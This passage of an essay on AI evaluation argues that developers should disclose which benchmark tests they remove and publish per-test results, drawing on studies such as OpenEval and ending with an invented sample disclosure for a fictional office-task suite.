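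Disclosing a change does not always reveal its effect. OpenAI also tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problem-solving in laboratory work. OpenAI disclosed that the model had to choose a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

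SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But someone who read only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. The second score corrected that impression, which a footnote about the answer format would not have done. Evaluators who remove tests should report the score with and without them, because readers can seldom guess the effect from a description of what was removed.

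Developers also leave out whole suites. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The announcements for 27 releases highlighted no benchmarks. Readers therefore had no rival developer's score to compare for most of the benchmarks, however carefully each company described its removals.

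Baack and colleagues argue that companies choose benchmarks partly to tell a favourable story. But some of the variety in their choices arises simply because the releases included models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and those models need different tests. The study can't show how often companies used part of a suite, because the researchers combined most variants of a benchmark into one entry and did not examine model cards.

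A company could apply the same reporting list to missing suites by naming every suite it ran, marking those whose scores it did not publish, and giving a reason for each omission. This would be especially useful when an announcement gives an average over several suites.

### Publishing the result of every test

The most complete disclosure is a table with one row for each run of each test. Readers could then reverse any removal that involved a completed run, apply their own exclusions, or compare two systems on the tests they share.

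Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation can become a science only if evaluators release the content of each test, the model's response and the score, along with the test conditions. Their OpenEval collection has more than 8 million responses to over 225,000 items from 64 datasets.

They show what can be learned from such data with results from 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a suite of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's result on that question and its score on the rest. The correlation was 0.84 for one question, which strong models usually answered correctly and weak models usually did not. It was near zero or negative for a few others, which is a warning sign much like the negative discrimination that Truong and colleagues looked for.

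Readers could use the same method to check a developer's removals. Suppose a developer removes 20 tests as defective, but in other models' results those tests separate strong systems from weak ones as well as the rest of the suite does. The tests could still be defective, but the developer would need to provide good evidence.

Jiang and colleagues also analysed 1,000 deduction questions from the bAbI suite. In a typical question, the model reads that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and must name the animal Emily fears. The questions fell into three groups that depended largely on which animal was the correct answer, so models seemed to differ partly in which animals they tended to name, not just in how well they deduce. If an evaluator happened to remove mostly questions with the answer "wolf", one model's score could rise and another's fall without either having improved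 at deduction.

Once all this is public, developers may train on the questions, on purpose or by accident. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues proposed encrypting test data and limiting access to it. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favors the people who hold the data, and that more researchers could detect such contamination if they had the questions and responses.

Their reply is convincing for suites like MMLU, whose questions are already public, but less so for a private suite, because detecting that a model has memorised the questions doesn't make them useful again.

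Readers can undo a removal without seeing the questions if they have a table of passes and failures under permanent test numbers. Such a table usually reveals very little about the tests. The main exception is a multiple-choice suite whose questions, along with the model's answers, have passed through the developer's own servers. The developer could use the table to find which answers were correct and train on them. To prevent this, the suite's owner could withhold the table from developers until it retires the questions.

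Hazardous material is a stronger reason for secrecy. A model's correct answers to questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and even a descriptive test name might reveal which steps a model can assist with. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. The third party could read each removed test and confirm the stated reason for removing it, while the public report still gave the counts and scores. The statement should specify what the third party checked, because a general statement that it reviewed the evaluation would not show whether it had looked at the removed tests.

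An evaluator could report which questions it removed from a private suite without revealing their content. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI worked with a centre at NIST to develop DualChem, a recent suite of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. The best models score about 67%, and Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the test. If a later evaluator removed 60 questions, it could publish the question numbers so that readers could check whether a rival had removed the same ones.

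How much work reporting takes depends on what the evaluator publishes. A table for 500 tests with five runs each has only 2,500 rows. Full records of what an agent did are much larger, and someone may have to check them for passwords, private information or dangerous content before release. Evaluators who follow the NAAIMES guide already keep these records, including the grader's, with the model version, code version and settings needed to interpret them. They could publish the table and keep the full records for an auditor.

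Independent testing can also reduce the need for trust. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a program from July 2026 in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on data kept out of training. This prevents developers who can't see the questions from reading them to decide which to exclude. The program begins with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it covers only a small part of what developers advertise. NIST would also have to disclose any tests it removed. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that a NIST centre is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

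### A sample disclosure

The following disclosure is for an invented suite of 200 office tasks. The first part is short enough to appear beside the score in a chart or an advertisement:

> Agent A passed 86.0% of 186 tests from OfficeTasks 2.1.0. The full suite has 200 tests. The score is 80.0% if the 14 removed tests count as failures.

The second part gives the calculations, including a comparison with a rival, Agent B.

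| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 160 of 186 | 86.0% |
| 95% sampling margin | | ±5.0 points |
| Coverage | 186 of 200 | 93.0% |
| Worst-case score | 160 of 200 | 80.0% |
| Score if every removed test counts as passed | 174 of 200 | 87.0% |
| Score before the removals of August 12 | 161 of 189 | 85.2% |
| Agent A on the tests it shares with Agent B | 156 of 181 | 86.2% |
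| Agent B on the same tests | 155 of 181 | 85.6% |

The third part accounts for every removed test.

| Tests | Reason | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 031, 032, 033, 107, 108, 164 | Inapplicable: the agent must listen to a recording | Agent A has no audio input, and its maker advertises it only for written documents | The tester, August 3, before the first run |
| 019, 056, 057, 120, 188 | Could not run: the laboratory's network blocks the calendar service that the test needs | The reference solutions could not connect either | The tester, August 4, before the first run |
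| 074, 141, 199 | Defective: the grader requires a file name that the instructions do not give | Reviewers wrote correct solutions that the grader rejected | Two outside reviewers, August 12, after the first run. They checked all 200 tests without seeing any agent's results |

The notes complete the record:

- Each agent attempted each test once. A power cut interrupted tests 012 and 013 before Agent A had answered, and the tester repeated both. The tester discarded no other runs.
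- Under the original grading, Agent A passed test 141 and failed tests 074 and 199.
- The tester also removed the three defective tests for Agent B, along with tests 005, 044, 090, 151 and 177, which needed a spreadsheet program missing from Agent B's test machine. Agent B passed 166 of its 192 tests, or 86.5%.
- An attached table gives both agents' results on every test they took.

Different readers can use this disclosure to calculate different scores. A buyer who needs an agent for written documents might accept that the six audio tests don't apply and the three defective tests shouldn't count. Only the five calendar tests are still uncertain, so Agent A passes between 83.8% and 86.4% of the remaining 191 tests. Someone who needs audio should count those six tests as failures, which gives a range of 80.0% to 84.0% on all 200.

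The late removals raised Agent A's score by 0.8 points. A reader who doubts that the three tests were defective can use 85.2%, the score with those tests included.

Agent B's reported score is slightly higher than Agent A's, but Agent A passed one more of the 181 tests they share, which is effectively a tie. The attached table shows that Agent B passed the six audio tests and five calendar tests that Agent A did not take. A buyer who needs those features has a good reason to choose Agent B, and could not have learned this from the reported scores or the scores on the shared tests.
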